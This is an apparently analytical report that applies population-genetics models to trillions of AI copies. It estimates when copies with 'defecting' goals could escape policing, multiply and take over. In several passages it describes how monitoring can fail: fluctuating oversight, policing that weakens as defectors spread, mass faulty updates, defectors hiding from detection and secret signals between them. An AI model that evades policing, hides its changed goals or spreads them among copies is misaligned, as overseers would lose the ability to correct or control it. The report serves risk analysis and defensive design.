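# Mutation, selection and drift in populations of AI copies: would defecting goals take over?

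## What does it mean for a goal to mutate and spread among AI copies?

An AI system is a set of files and the hardware that runs them. One trained system can run as thousands or millions of copies at once, and the copies, or the people and programs in charge of them, can start more. If this goes on for a million years, or a trillion, some copies may come to hold a goal that the others do not share, and that goal may spread if those copies multiply faster. We can work out when that would happen using population genetics, the mathematical study of how inherited variants become common or rare. Biologists developed its equations for genes, but they apply to anything that reproduces with some resemblance between parent and offspring.

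Opinions differ widely. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, quotes the technologist Perry Metzger, who says getting rid of Darwinian evolution would be "like trying to get rid of gravitation". Metzger expects selection wherever resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics. The short Edge essay *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* makes the same forecast for sentient machines, and Dan Hendrycks and a 2026 debate on evolvable AI have brought the question closer to present systems. On this view, a long-lived population of copies ends up with whatever goals are best at producing copies, and its makers' wishes matter only at the start.

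Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue for a very different future in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it feasible to preserve detailed values without loss, because digital error correction can undo copying mistakes. It would also make it feasible to run institutions that pursue those values for millions of years, plausibly trillions. For the longest spans, they assume that no rival on Earth can challenge the institution, so the stability is partly political. They claim only that this future is feasible, and they allow that someone could reasonably argue that the Darwinian outcome is the probable one.

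Much of the disagreement between these positions is about how often a changed goal gets past the checks, how much faster copies with that goal multiply, and how many times the population is replaced.

### Biological terms and their counterparts

A *defecting variant* is a copy whose heritable state gives it a goal that differs from the shared one in a way that affects how it spreads or obeys. A change only to a copy's prose style does not count. The other terms translate as follows.

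| Biology | AI copies |
|---|---|
| Organism | Copy, or instance: one running AI with its own state |
| Genotype | Heritable state: whatever passes from a copy to its offspring, such as weights (the numbers that training adjusts inside a neural network), prompts (written instructions) and stored memories |
| Phenotype | What the copy does, including the goal it pursues |
| Generation | Copying round: the time in which new copies replace the population once |
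| Mutation | A change that produces a defecting variant and escapes error correction; μ is its chance per copy per round |
| Fitness | The average number of copies that a copy leaves per round; s is a variant's extra growth relative to ordinary copies, after losses to policing |
| Immune defense | Policing: the rest of the population detects defecting variants and removes or repairs them |
| Drift | Change in the frequency of variants through chance alone |
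| Fixation | The point at which every copy descends from one variant and carries it |

The genetic analogy fits goals least well. A gene comes in distinct versions, so a biologist can count the carriers of each. An AI's goal might be equally distinct if its designers wrote it down as an explicit function, separate from the rest of the system's cognition. But human values, as Forethought points out, seem to be a mixture of many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, and if AI values are like that too, new experiences could occasionally shift them. An AI's goal might then change gradually, with no single moment of mutation, and someone would have to decide how much change counts as defecting.

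It is also hard to define a generation, because an operator can start a new copy from a running one, with everything the running copy has learned, or from a file saved long before. If every new copy comes from the saved file, none of them inherits changes that occur in running copies, however often the population turns over. Shulman had earlier described such an arrangement for emulations, which are software reproductions of individual human brains. Copies begin with the motives and loyalties of the saved version, and they can consent to deletion after a limited time, before experience changes their values. A copy could also run for centuries, learning all the while, and pass what it learned to its offspring. That would be closer to Lamarck's idea that animals inherit what their parents acquired than to Darwinian genetics.

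AI copies could change through both blind errors and deliberate edits, since a hardware fault can flip a bit and an engineer (or a copy) can rewrite a prompt on purpose. Biological mutations are blind, whereas corporations, in Yudkowsky's comparison, change mainly through large, intelligently designed alterations, with a little selection through bankruptcy. Blind errors in a designed machine will mostly break it. Freitas and Merkle (2004) argue in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that engineers arrive at a design by steps quite unlike random physical damage. A random error is therefore unlikely to produce another design that works, let alone a better one. Deliberate edits don't have this limitation, and a single faulty update can reach a billion copies in an afternoon. Any estimate of μ based only on hardware faults omits these edits.

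### Lewontin's conditions and Price's equation

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave what became the standard test for whether natural selection acts on a population. Individuals must differ in their traits, the differences must affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring must resemble their parents in those traits. The test isn't specific to DNA. Freitas and Merkle use similar criteria (multiplication, heredity and variability) and call replicators that lack variability only "units of selection". A trillion perfect copies would lack variability, so if an accident destroyed half of them, the survivors would have the same traits as the copies that were lost.

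Lewontin's conditions settle whether selection acts and leave open how strongly. For that, Yudkowsky turns to an equation by George Price. Let z be some characteristic of a copy, w the number of copies it leaves in a round, and W the population's average w. If offspring have exactly their parent's z, the population's average z changes in one round by

Δz = Cov(w, z) / W

Here Cov(w, z), the covariance, is the average of w × z minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when copies with more of the characteristic leave more offspring.

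Suppose 100 of 1,000 copies hold a defecting goal. Let z = 1 for the defectors and z = 0 for the rest, so the average z is the defectors' share, 10%. Each ordinary copy leaves one copy in the next round, and each defector leaves 1.1 on average. The next round has 900 ordinary copies and 110 defectors, so the defectors' share is 110/1,010, or 10.89%. In Price's equation, the covariance is 0.11 − (1.01 × 0.1) = 0.009, and dividing it by W = 1.01 gives the same rise of 0.89 percentage points.

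In general, if defectors have a share p of the population and an advantage s, their share changes by sp(1 − p)/(1 + sp) per round. Selection is weak while defectors are rare because p(1 − p), the variance of z, is small. With one defector among a trillion copies, a 10% advantage adds a tenth of a copy in the first round.

Offspring do not always match their parents, so the full equation has a second term for the average difference between them. Suppose that ordinary copies catch one in ten of the defectors' offspring and restore the original goal. Then 11 of the 110 new defectors revert, leaving 99 defectors among 1,010 copies, or 9.80%. Their share falls even though they copy faster. We write s for the net advantage after such losses. For a rare variant of this kind, s is about −1%, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

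Fitness in Price's equation is relative. Yudkowsky gives the example of a gene whose bearer saves the whole species from extinction. The gene gains no share of the population, because every genotype benefits equally. Likewise, a copy gains no share by policing diligently on everyone's behalf, and a defecting goal does not spread by harming all copies equally. A goal with no effect on copying has zero covariance with fitness, however bad it is for the makers, so only drift or further mutation changes how common it is.

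Forethought thinks values might settle down by default under certain conditions, one of which is that AI systems are equally good at pursuing instrumental goals, such as gaining resources, whatever they ultimately want. In Price's terms, this puts the covariance near zero. That is a large assumption, because two copies may be equally able to multiply but differ in whether they do. A copy that respects a limit on copying will leave fewer copies than one that ignores it, unless policing makes up the difference.

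### Why replication and competition are not enough

Yudkowsky disputes Metzger's inference from "replicators compete" to "evolution continues". Corporations compete, die and occasionally spin off new corporations. But much of a corporation's character comes from its key officers, who cannot divide themselves, so the new corporation resembles its parent only loosely. If great-great-grandchildren no longer resemble their ancestors, selection more than four generations back no longer has any effect. DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million bases per generation. That is accurate enough for a gene with a 3% advantage to spread through a population over 768 generations, and for another gene that depends on it to arise afterwards.

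Stars are the extreme case of selection without inheritance. Those that burn out early disappear and the longer-lived ones remain, but no star passes its longevity on to another. An operator who deletes misbehaving copies every evening and restarts from the same saved file is selecting in the same way. The effect never accumulates, because each new set of copies inherits nothing from the previous day's survivors.

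Copies that do inherit from one another would easily pass the heredity test, because digital copying is accurate. That accuracy protects the original goal, but it also protects a defecting goal once one is in the heritable state, so accurate copying alone is not enough to rely on.

Self-replicating nanodevices would also copy digitally, and Yudkowsky would limit their evolution by keeping variance low. The covariance in Price's equation, unlike a correlation, shrinks as the quantities vary less. A population whose members hardly differ therefore hardly evolves, even if the small differences correlate strongly with reproduction. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, had suggested encrypting the replication instructions so that one flipped bit scrambles the whole decrypted text. A device with damaged instructions then fails outright instead of working slightly differently.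 Each offspring also receives a copy of the original encrypted instructions, so a mistake in assembling one device isn't passed to its offspring.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader asked why a simple integrity check would not do instead of encryption, such as a checksum, a short number computed from a file, which changes if the file does. The answer was that damage to the check could leave a working mutant, whereas damage to the decryption routine leaves the instructions unreadable. Freitas and Merkle do recommend checksums, and in their design a wrong value would halt construction or make the device mark itself for disposal. Another reader doubted that anyone would keep the encryption, since constant decryption takes effort and a device that cannot change cannot adapt. That worry is fair wherever protected and unprotected replicators compete, but it has less force where one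 designer controls them all.

The encrypted file does not protect against heritable errors that arise outside the instructions. Yudkowsky calls these "prions", after the misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without any change in a gene. Freitas and Merkle quote an earlier version of his idea, in which a defect in a lever arm does not break the arm but reappears in every lever arm that the device helps to build. Inspecting the instructions would not reveal the defect. Yudkowsky expects such errors to matter little, because they would rarely help reproduction much. A device that needs one carbon atom fewer might copy itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000, an improvement of one part in a hundred million.

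This reassurance is weaker for AI copies, because a check on the weights does not cover prompts, notes or stored memories. A copy that writes instructions for its successors could pass on a changed goal even if every weight is copied correctly. A paragraph of text can alter what an AI does far more than a missing carbon atom alters a robot arm. This fits Freitas and Merkle's general rule that replicators become less safe as they pass more versatile memory stores to their offspring.

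Yudkowsky also argues that low turnover would limit evolution. Forty doublings turn one device into a trillion, and about 266 would use up the roughly 10^80 atoms in the visible universe, so growth ends after few generations. After that, evolution needs frequent deaths to free up resources. Yudkowsky therefore counts generations by the fraction of the population that is newly created, rather than by elapsed time. Durable nanodevices that had consumed the Earth might go through less than one generation before the Sun died.

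### The one-step reply

Yudkowsky agrees that selection can build complex adaptations when replicators vary substantially, inherit faithfully and turn over often, and their traits stay correlated with reproduction through many rounds. A commenter on the post replied that a disaster may not require complex adaptations. If nanobots keep replicating until a separate circuit shuts replication off, a mutation that disables the circuit in one nanobot's offspring could start exponential growth with a single step of selection. The commenter also drew on the economist Robin Hanson's work on space colonization, in which colonizers that burn resources recklessly for speed could start out very rare and eventually dominate the frontier without becoming any more complex.

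The reply is right, and it changes which of Yudkowsky's conditions matter here. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) similarly argues that the standard conditions for natural selection are enough for a limited type of evolution but not for the open-ended kind. A defecting goal needs only the limited type to take over, because it does not need a long series of improvements. The goal must be heritable, its holders must leave more copies than the others, and there must be enough rounds of copying for it to spread.

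The nanobot example assumes that one likely change is enough, which designers can try to prevent. Yudkowsky, again in Freitas and Merkle's book, asks whether anyone has audited a replicator's design against probable point mutations to confirm that none leads to another viable design. A design whose brake fails when a single part fails would not pass that audit.

### The reference population

To make these arguments comparable, this report uses a reference population of N = 10^12 copies alive at one time, with one copying round a day for a trillion years. That gives about 3.65 × 10^14 rounds and 3.65 × 10^26 new copies. Assuming daily rounds gives selection many opportunities to act. If each copy ran for a million years before a new one replaced it, the same trillion years would contain only a million rounds.

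Drift depends on the effective population size, Ne. This is the size of an idealized population in which chance would change frequencies as strongly as it does in the real one. In the idealized population, every copy is equally likely to be the source of each new copy. If Ne were the full 10^12, chance would typically change the frequency of a variant carried by half the copies by about five parts in ten million per round. If all new copies came from a few thousand saved files, Ne might be closer to a few thousand.

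Over 10^14 rounds of copying, an advantage can matter a great deal even if it is too small to matter over a few dozen rounds of nanodevice copying. Yudkowsky's 768 generations take about two years. Even the prion's advantage, an s of roughly 10^-8, would carry a variant from one copy to half the population in about 2.8 billion rounds, or 7.6 million years, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the time available. This assumes that chance does not eliminate the variant early on, although that is by far its most likely fate.

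The population can end up in one of three states. In a *takeover*, a defecting variant reaches fixation. This is a risk when s is positive and new variants keep arriving. In a *persistent minority*, s is negative, so the defectors' share shrinks, but mutation replaces them as fast as they disappear. With *no defectors*, μ is so small that none arises, or the few that do soon vanish. At μ = 10^-12, the reference population produces an average of one new defector a day. At μ = 10^-30, its chance of producing even one in the whole trillion years is about 1 in 2,700.

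## When does one rare variant take over a population?

At μ = 10^-12, the reference population gains about one new defector a day. Even if every new defector has a small net advantage, most of their lineages end within a few days, because a lineage of one copy ends if that copy leaves no successor.

### Why most advantageous variants die out

Geneticists calculate a lineage's chance of lasting by following it while it is too small to affect the rest of the population. Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, credits the statistician Ronald Fisher with bringing this method, the branching process, into genetics. The mathematician I. J. Bienaymé had solved the same problem for family names in 1845. In this model, each copy leaves a random number of copies in the next round, independently of the others. If a trillion new copies are each made from a randomly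 chosen source, the number made from any given copy follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare events. A copy with advantage s leaves 1 + s copies on average, so it leaves none with probability e^(−(1+s)), which is about 37% when s is small.

Haldane (1927), in *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection*, extended this to the lineage's whole future. Let q be the chance that a lineage starting from one copy eventually dies out. If that copy leaves k copies, all k of their lineages must die out too, which happens with probability q^k. Averaging q^k over the Poisson distribution gives

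q = e^(−(1+s)(1−q))

Now let y = 1 − q, the chance of survival, and take logarithms:

(1 + s)y = −ln(1 − y) = y + y²/2 + y³/3 + …

Subtracting y from both sides and dividing by y gives s = y/2 + y²/3 + …. When s is small, the terms after y/2 hardly matter, so **y ≈ 2s**. A variant with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of lasting, regardless of the population's size.

For larger advantages, the chance is below 2s. With s = 10%, the full equation gives 17.6%, so more than four in five such variants die out. Even a variant that leaves twice as many copies as its neighbors dies out 20.3% of the time. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports 200,000 simulations of the same process at each value of s, in a population of 250,000. The simulated chance is close to 2s for small s and below 2s for larger s.

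A small advantage does little for a new variant because most of the risk of dying out comes before the advantage has had time to act. A lineage with no advantage has a 37% chance of dying out in the first round, 53% by the second and 63% by the third. Fisher calculated that 2% of such lineages last 100 rounds, and that the survivors average 50 copies. Over those 100 rounds, an advantage of one in a million raises the expected number of copies by only 0.01%.

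The variant's risk of dying out by chance falls as its lineage grows. If n copies carry the variant, all of their lineages die out with probability (1 − 2s)^n, or about e^(−2sn), which is 14% when n = 1/s. Desai and Fisher (2006), in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, treat a lineage of about this size as established, meaning that selection now governs its growth. At s = 10^-6 that is a million copies, only a millionth of the reference population. Reaching that size is slow. Bürger (2026), in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes*, derives a limit on how long early extinction remains a concern. For small s, after about 4.6/s rounds, or 12,600 years in this example, the chance of having survived so far is within 1% of the chance of surviving forever.

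A variant that keeps reappearing will probably succeed in the end. It must appear ln(2)/(2s) times to have an even chance of succeeding at least once, which is about 350,000 times at s = 10^-6. At one new defector a day, that takes about 950 years.

### Kimura's formula

Haldane's 2s applies to advantageous variants in a large population. *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population* (Kimura, 1962) also covers neutral and disadvantageous variants. It treats a variant's frequency x as a continuous quantity that selection moves in one direction and chance moves in either. The haploid case applies to AI copies, because each individual carries a single version of the heritable state. In each round, selection changes x by s·x(1 − x) on average, and chance adds a variance of x(1 − x)/Ne.

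Let u(x) be the probability that a variant at frequency x eventually takes over. It must equal the average of u one round later, which leads to the equation

s·x(1 − x)·u′ + ½·[x(1 − x)/Ne]·u″ = 0

The factor x(1 − x) cancels, leaving u″ = −2Nes·u′, where Nes means Ne × s. The slope u′ is therefore proportional to e^(−2Nesx). Since u must be 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1,

u(x) = (1 − e^(−2Nesx)) / (1 − e^(−2Nes))

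A new variant starts as one copy among N, so x = 1/N and its chance of takeover is

**φ = (1 − e^(−2sNe/N)) / (1 − e^(−2Nes))**

The numerator depends on the variant's starting share. For small s it is close to 2sNe/N, which is Haldane's 2s multiplied by Ne/N. Ne/N falls below 1 when some copies have far more successors than others, and random drift is then stronger than it would be if Ne equaled N. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* gives an equivalent rule, in which the survival chance is 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring. If one copy in a thousand, chosen at random, becomes the source of a thousand new copies and the others leave none, the variance is 999 instead of 1, and an advantageous variant's survival chance is about a thousand times smaller.

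The denominator accounts for the population being finite, and its value depends on Nes. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, put the boundary between drift and selection at s ≈ 1/(2Ne):

- If Nes is well above 1, the denominator is close to 1 and φ ≈ 2sNe/N.
- If Nes is close to 0, whatever its sign, drift rules and φ ≈ 1/N. Every copy alive today is then equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole future population.
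- If Nes is well below −1, φ ≈ (2|s|Ne/N)·e^(−2Ne|s|), which shrinks exponentially as the population grows.

The test works at every frequency because x(1 − x) cancels. When a variant is very rare or very common, selection and drift weaken in the same proportion.

For the reference population, with Ne equal to the full 10^12, the formula gives these chances for a single new variant:

| Net advantage s | 2Nes | Chance of takeover |
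|---|---|---|
| +10^-6 | 2,000,000 | 2 × 10^-6 |
| +10^-12 | 2 | 2.3 × 10^-12 |
| 0 | 0 | 10^-12 |
| −10^-12 | −2 | 3.1 × 10^-13 |
| −10^-11 | −20 | 4.1 × 10^-20 |
| −10^-10 | −200 | 2.8 × 10^-97 |
| −10^-6 | −2,000,000 | about 10^-868,595 |

Advantages or disadvantages well below one part in a trillion make almost no difference to a variant's chance of taking over. A disadvantage of one part in ten billion is far too small to measure, but it rules out takeover for practical purposes. These figures depend heavily on the effective population size, Ne. If Ne were only a few thousand, a variant with a disadvantage of one part in a million (s = −10^-6) would be effectively neutral.

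### Population size magnifies the sign of s

McCandlish, Epstein and Plotkin (2013), in *Formal properties of the probability of fixation*, discuss an exact identity that shows why the table is so lopsided. It holds for the Moran process, a model in which copies reproduce one at a time and each new copy replaces an existing one. If u(s) is a single variant's chance of takeover, then

u(s)/u(−s) = e^((N−1)s)

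Here s is a difference in the logarithm of fitness, which is almost the same as our s when both are small. At s = 10^-6, an advantageous variant in a population of 1,000 is 0.1% more likely to take over than an equally disadvantageous one. In a population of a million it is 2.7 times as likely, and in a population of a trillion about 10^434,000 times. Doubling N roughly squares the ratio. (Kimura's formula with Ne = N gives twice the exponent, because drift is twice as strong in the Moran process.)

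The number of defectors grows in proportion to the population size, N. A larger population is still safer when s is negative, because each defector's chance of taking over falls exponentially with N, which far outweighs the increase in their number. When s is positive, that chance stays near 2s however large the population is, so more defectors mean a higher risk of takeover.

If s = −10^-11 and μ = 10^-12, the reference population produces 3.65 × 10^14 defectors over a trillion years, and the expected number of takeovers is 0.000015. A population of a billion copies would produce a thousandth as many defectors, but the expected number of takeovers would be about 360, because drift would outweigh such a small disadvantage in a population of that size.

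### How long a takeover takes

When s is positive, Nμ new defectors arise per round and each succeeds with probability 2s. Over T rounds, the expected number of successful variants is therefore

**2NμsT**

This assumes that Ne = N. If they differ, Ne replaces N. The textbook chapter *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022) shows that the number of new variants is proportional to N and each one's chance of taking over is proportional to Ne/N, so N cancels. When Ne = N, the average wait for a successful variant is 1/(2Nμs) rounds.

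At s = 10^-6, the reference population has 2NsT = 7.3 × 10^20, so μ must be below about 1.4 × 10^-21 for the expected number of successes in a trillion years to be less than one. At that rate, half a million defectors would still arise in that time, each with a two-in-a-million chance of success. An expected number of one still means a 63% chance of at least one success. To reduce that chance to one in a thousand, μ must be about 1.4 × 10^-24.

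The limit on μ tightens slightly less than in proportion to s. If s were 10% instead of one in a million, it would be 100,000 times as large, and the limit for one expected success would be about 90,000 times as strict, at about 1.6 × 10^-26. Changing the sign of s would affect the limit far more.

A successful variant then has to spread. The ratio of defectors to ordinary copies grows by a factor of 1 + s each round. It starts at about 1/N and reaches about N when one ordinary copy is left, so it must grow by a factor of N². The sweep time is therefore

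**ln(N²)/ln(1 + s) ≈ 2 ln(N)/s rounds**

A variant with a selective advantage of s = 10^-6 takes 55 million rounds, or about 151,000 years, to take over the population, compared with roughly a year and a half at s = 10%.

For very small advantages, 2 ln(N)/s overestimates the time to fixation, because the lineages that survive their early rounds are mostly ones that chance has already made large. Desai and Fisher count from when a lineage has about 1/s copies, and estimate that it takes ln(Ns)/s rounds to reach a large share of the population and about twice as long to fix. For s = 10^-6, that is 38,000 years to a large share and 76,000 to fixation. *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation* finds that individual sweep times can vary substantially around the average, even in very large populations.

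A sweep is brief compared with a trillion years, but it may last longer than the wait for the next successful variant. At μ = 10^-12 and s = 10^-6, a new one arises on average every 1,370 years, so dozens would be spreading at once. According to *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process*, sweeps happen one at a time only if Ne × μ is below about 0.01, and here it is 1. The formula 2NμsT then gives the number of successful variants, and several of them can together replace the original goal before any one reaches fixation.

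Variants that spread at the same time also compete. The same chapter describes *E. coli* populations that biologists followed for 60,000 generations. Some mutations became very common and then disappeared as fitter lineages overtook them. Among AI copies, the first defecting goal to spread might not be the one that lasts. A loyal lineage that happened to copy itself faster could also displace a defecting one.

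### When the advantage fluctuates

These results all assume a constant s. Kimura also considered an s that varies randomly from round to round, with variance V, in the same way for every carrier of the variant. This could happen to AI copies if, for example, operators kept adjusting their monitoring. In one of Kimura's examples, the average s is positive but only a tenth of V, and a variant that already makes up 1% of a very large population has about a 3% chance of taking over. With a constant s equal to that average, it would almost certainly take over.

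Fluctuations can also help a variant that is at a disadvantage on average. Suppose that s averages −10^-6 in the reference population, with a standard deviation of about 0.3% (V = 10^-5). Kimura's equations give a single variant a takeover chance of about 4 × 10^-14, which is only 27 times smaller than a neutral variant's chance. With a constant s of −10^-6, the chance was 10^-868,595. The exact figure depends on how one models the fluctuations, but the huge exponents in the table hold only if V is much smaller than |s|. A disadvantage of 1% would meet that condition even if s had a standard deviation of 1%, because V would be only 10^-4. Designers should therefore aim for a disadvantage that is clearly larger than any plausible fluctuation.

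### When copies do not succeed or fail independently

The branching process assumes that each copy's luck is independent, so a lineage of a million copies is fairly unlikely to die out. Policing could break that assumption. If finding one defector led to a search for every copy with the same change, a large lineage could disappear in a single round. Suppose the chance of such a discovery is one in a million per round. At s = 10^-6, a lineage needs about 14 million rounds to reach a large share of the population, and its chance of going undiscovered that long is about one in a million. The lineage would also face the risk of dying out early.

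The formulas also assume a well-mixed population, in which any copy can replace any other, and a fixed population size. A defecting variant might increase the population size by acquiring more hardware. Joshi and colleagues find that a variant's chance of taking over can be much higher than 2s if it enlarges the whole population while it is still rare, but the effect is small when the population is already large. In their simplest model, where the total grows in proportion to the variant's share, a variant with s = 10^-6 in the reference population would benefit noticeably only if its takeover would raise the number of copies about a millionfold.

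### When policing weakens as defectors spread

The most worrying case is when s depends on how common defectors are. If ordinary copies police the defectors, fewer are left to do so as defectors spread, so s could start negative and become positive.

Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, analyze a model that fits this case. Copies meet in pairs, and each copy's fitness depends on its own type and on the types it meets. Suppose that ordinary copies always have a fitness of 1. A defector has 0.99 when it meets an ordinary copy, which may report it, and 1.02 when it meets another defector. If defectors make up a share x of the population, their net advantage is

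s = −0.01 + 0.03x

This is −1% when they are rare, zero when they make up a third of the population and +2% when they are nearly everywhere.

A single defector's lineage has to reach one third of the population by luck, because selection works against it until then. Antal and Scheuring show that its chance of taking over shrinks exponentially with N. With these numbers and a trillion copies, the chance has about 700 million zeros after the decimal point. A milder form of the problem arises when a variant is useless until others share it. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* makes this point about language mutations, which may not help the first individual to have one. Such mutations are less likely to take over, and they take longer when they do. A secret signal between defectors would have the same disadvantage.

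But selection favors defectors once they pass the threshold. *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009) analyzes the limit in which chance plays no part, where defectors take over if and only if they start above the threshold. Kimura's formula for a single new variant is therefore a poor guide to the risk, because the main danger is an event that changes many copies at once. A faulty update that turned a billion copies into defectors would affect only 0.1% of the reference population, and policing would remove them. If the update changed 400 billion copies, defectors would start with 40% of the population and an advantage of 0.2%. That advantage would rise towards 2% as they spread, and they would almost certainly take over within about five years.

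## How many defectors persist, and when do copying errors erase a goal?

When s is negative, defectors can persist as a minority. Its size depends on how often new defectors arise and how quickly policing removes them. If copying errors are frequent enough, defectors stop being a minority and the original goal disappears.

### The balance between mutation and policing

Suppose that an ordinary copy leaves one copy per round and a defector leaves 1 − |s| on average. A fraction μ of the ordinary copies' offspring become defectors, and no defector's offspring change back by chance. If defectors have a share x of the population, the ordinary share changes in one round from 1 − x to

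(1 − x)(1 − μ)/(1 − |s|x)

The denominator is the average number of copies that a copy leaves. The share stays the same when |s|x = μ, so at balance

**x = μ/|s|**

For the reference population with |s| = 0.01, this gives:

| μ | New defectors per day | Average number at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-15 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 10^-12 | 1 | 100 |
| 10^-9 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The last column is 100 times the middle one because a new defector's lineage shrinks by an average of 1% per daily round, so over its whole existence the lineage averages 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 days of a defector running. A population that starts with no defectors gets 99% of the way to the balance in about 15 months.

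These are averages, and chance matters more in some rows than in others. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) notes that a finite population behaves much like an infinite one if Nμ is well above 1. At μ = 10^-9, Nμ is 1,000, and the number of defectors would typically stay within a few percent of 100,000. At μ = 10^-15, a new defector appears about once in 1,000 days, and its lineage usually ends within a few days. The population would have no defectors on about 99% of days and an average of about a dozen on the others.

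Stricter policing reduces the number of defectors present, but not the number that arise. If policing raised |s| from 1% to 10%, 10,000 defectors would remain instead of 100,000, but a thousand new ones would still appear every day. Biologists know a version of this as the Haldane-Muller principle. Wilke (2005) explains in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* that the average fitness a population loses to harmful mutations depends, in many cases, only on the mutation rate. This is because more harmful mutations reduce each carrier's fitness more but have fewer carriers.

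### Why a small minority matters

A hundred thousand defectors are one ten-millionth of the reference population, and with s at −1% they have practically no chance of taking over. They could still do harm, and how much depends on their positions. One defector in charge of distributing updates could do more harm than 100,000 defectors that only answer questions. Even at μ = 10^-15, about 3.65 × 10^11 defectors would arise over a trillion years, and any of them might be in such a position.

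A standing minority also leaves operators less time to respond if policing fails. Suppose a fault in the monitoring changes s from −1% to +1%. If 100,000 defectors are already present, their lineages are practically certain to survive, and they make up half the population after about 4.4 years. If μ is 10^-15, there are probably no defectors when the fault begins. The chance that a lasting lineage starts within a year is about 1%, so operators would probably have time to repair the monitoring.

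Finally, a defector that policing would normally remove might acquire a second change that hides it. The more defectors there are, the more often this will happen.

### Eigen's error threshold

The formula x = μ/|s| stops working when μ reaches |s|, because the defectors' share cannot exceed 100%. Beyond that point, mutation converts ordinary copies faster than policing removes the converts, and the original goal disappears even from an infinitely large population. The chemist Manfred Eigen described this limit in 1971, while studying how the first self-replicating molecules could have stored information. His work grew into quasispecies theory, which Wilke shows is mathematically the same as the theory of mutation-selection balance, extended to long sequences.

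Take a file of L bits, and let ε be the chance that copying changes any one of them. If errors are independent, the chance of a perfect copy is

(1 − ε)^L ≈ e^(−εL)

Eigen called the original, best-copying version the *master sequence*. Suppose that it leaves σ times as many copies as any damaged version, that all damaged versions do equally well, and that no lucky error ever repairs one. The number σ is the master's superiority. Only perfect copies add to the master's numbers, so it holds its place only if

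σ(1 − ε)^L > 1

Taking logarithms, and using ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ε for small ε, gives the maximum length of the file:

**L < ln(σ)/ε**

In *Recombination and Error Thresholds in Finite Populations*, Ochoa and Harvey follow the same steps to find the highest tolerable error rate, ln(σ)/L.

An AI model with 10^12 parameters of sixteen bits each has L = 1.6 × 10^13 bits. If an undamaged model leaves twice as many copies as a damaged one, the maximum tolerable error rate is 0.693/(1.6 × 10^13), or about 4 × 10^-14 per bit per copy. At that rate, half of all copies would contain at least one error.

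The original becomes much less common well before the error rate reaches the tolerable limit. If Q is the chance of a perfect copy and σ is the original's superiority, its share of the population at equilibrium is (σQ − 1)/(σ − 1). When σ is 2, its share is 87% at a tenth of the limit and only 41% at half of it.

The tolerable error rate depends on the logarithm of the superiority, so raising σ from 2 to 1,000 would make that rate only ten times as high. The limit is much stricter when the superiority is small, as it may be if a change of goal doesn't damage a copy's abilities at all and only policing gives the original goal an edge. With |s| = 0.01, the tolerable rate is about 6 × 10^-16.

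That calculation treats every bit as essential to the goal, which is surely too strict. Ochoa and Harvey point out that adding "junk" positions to a sequence does not affect how the rest of it evolves. If only one bit in a thousand mattered, the tolerable error rate would be a thousand times as high. The calculation also assumes that copies are made from other copies, not from one saved file. ε counts only the errors that checksums and similar checks miss.

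### What the threshold does not mean

Crossing the threshold does not make the population die out. In one example from Bull and colleagues, the favored type leaves three copies per round and the other type leaves two, but the favored type loses twice as large a fraction of its offspring to mutation. The favored type disappears when its loss reaches 50%. The other type is then losing 25% and still leaves 1.5 unmutated copies per round. It dies out only when its own loss reaches 50%. For AI copies, the original goal would be gone, but the data centers would still be full of working systems.

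In Eigen's model, a population past the error threshold spreads evenly over all possible sequences. A trillion copies of a file with 1.6 × 10^13 bits are too few to do that. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* explains that a finite population instead drifts through the possible sequences.

The threshold also depends on how errors affect copying speed, which biologists call the fitness landscape. Eigen's formula assumes a landscape with a single peak, where one type copies faster than all the others and the others copy equally fast. On a landscape with several peaks, a type that copies more slowly can win at high error rates if errors harm it less, an effect called *survival of the flattest*. Wilke cites experiments with digital organisms in which this happened consistently in populations of only 250. A goal that a model stores redundantly could therefore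 outlast one that makes its holders copy faster but can be destroyed by a few flipped bits.

Biologists disagree about whether the error threshold exists when some errors are lethal. Wilke argues that it does not, because dead variants do not compete with the original. *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* concludes that it does. Eigen's condition suggests that lethal errors raise the threshold and remove it only if every error is lethal. If nine in ten errors stop a copy from working, whether it was an original or already damaged, they reduce both kinds equally and give neither an advantage. Only the remaining tenth turns originals into working variants, so the tolerable error rate rises tenfold, to about 4 × 10^-13.

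The encryption that the Foresight Institute suggested for nanodevices would make nearly every error lethal. The population would then have practically no error threshold, but too many errors could still kill it off. With one error per copy on average, only 37% of copies would work, so each working copy would have to make about 2.7 copies to replace itself.

A finite population loses the master sequence at a slightly lower error rate than an infinite one, because chance can remove the last few originals. Martin Nowak and Peter Schuster calculated the size of this shift in 1989. Ochoa and Harvey rewrite their result as a fractional reduction in the tolerable error rate, which for long sequences is about

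2√(σ − 1)/(ln(σ)·√N)

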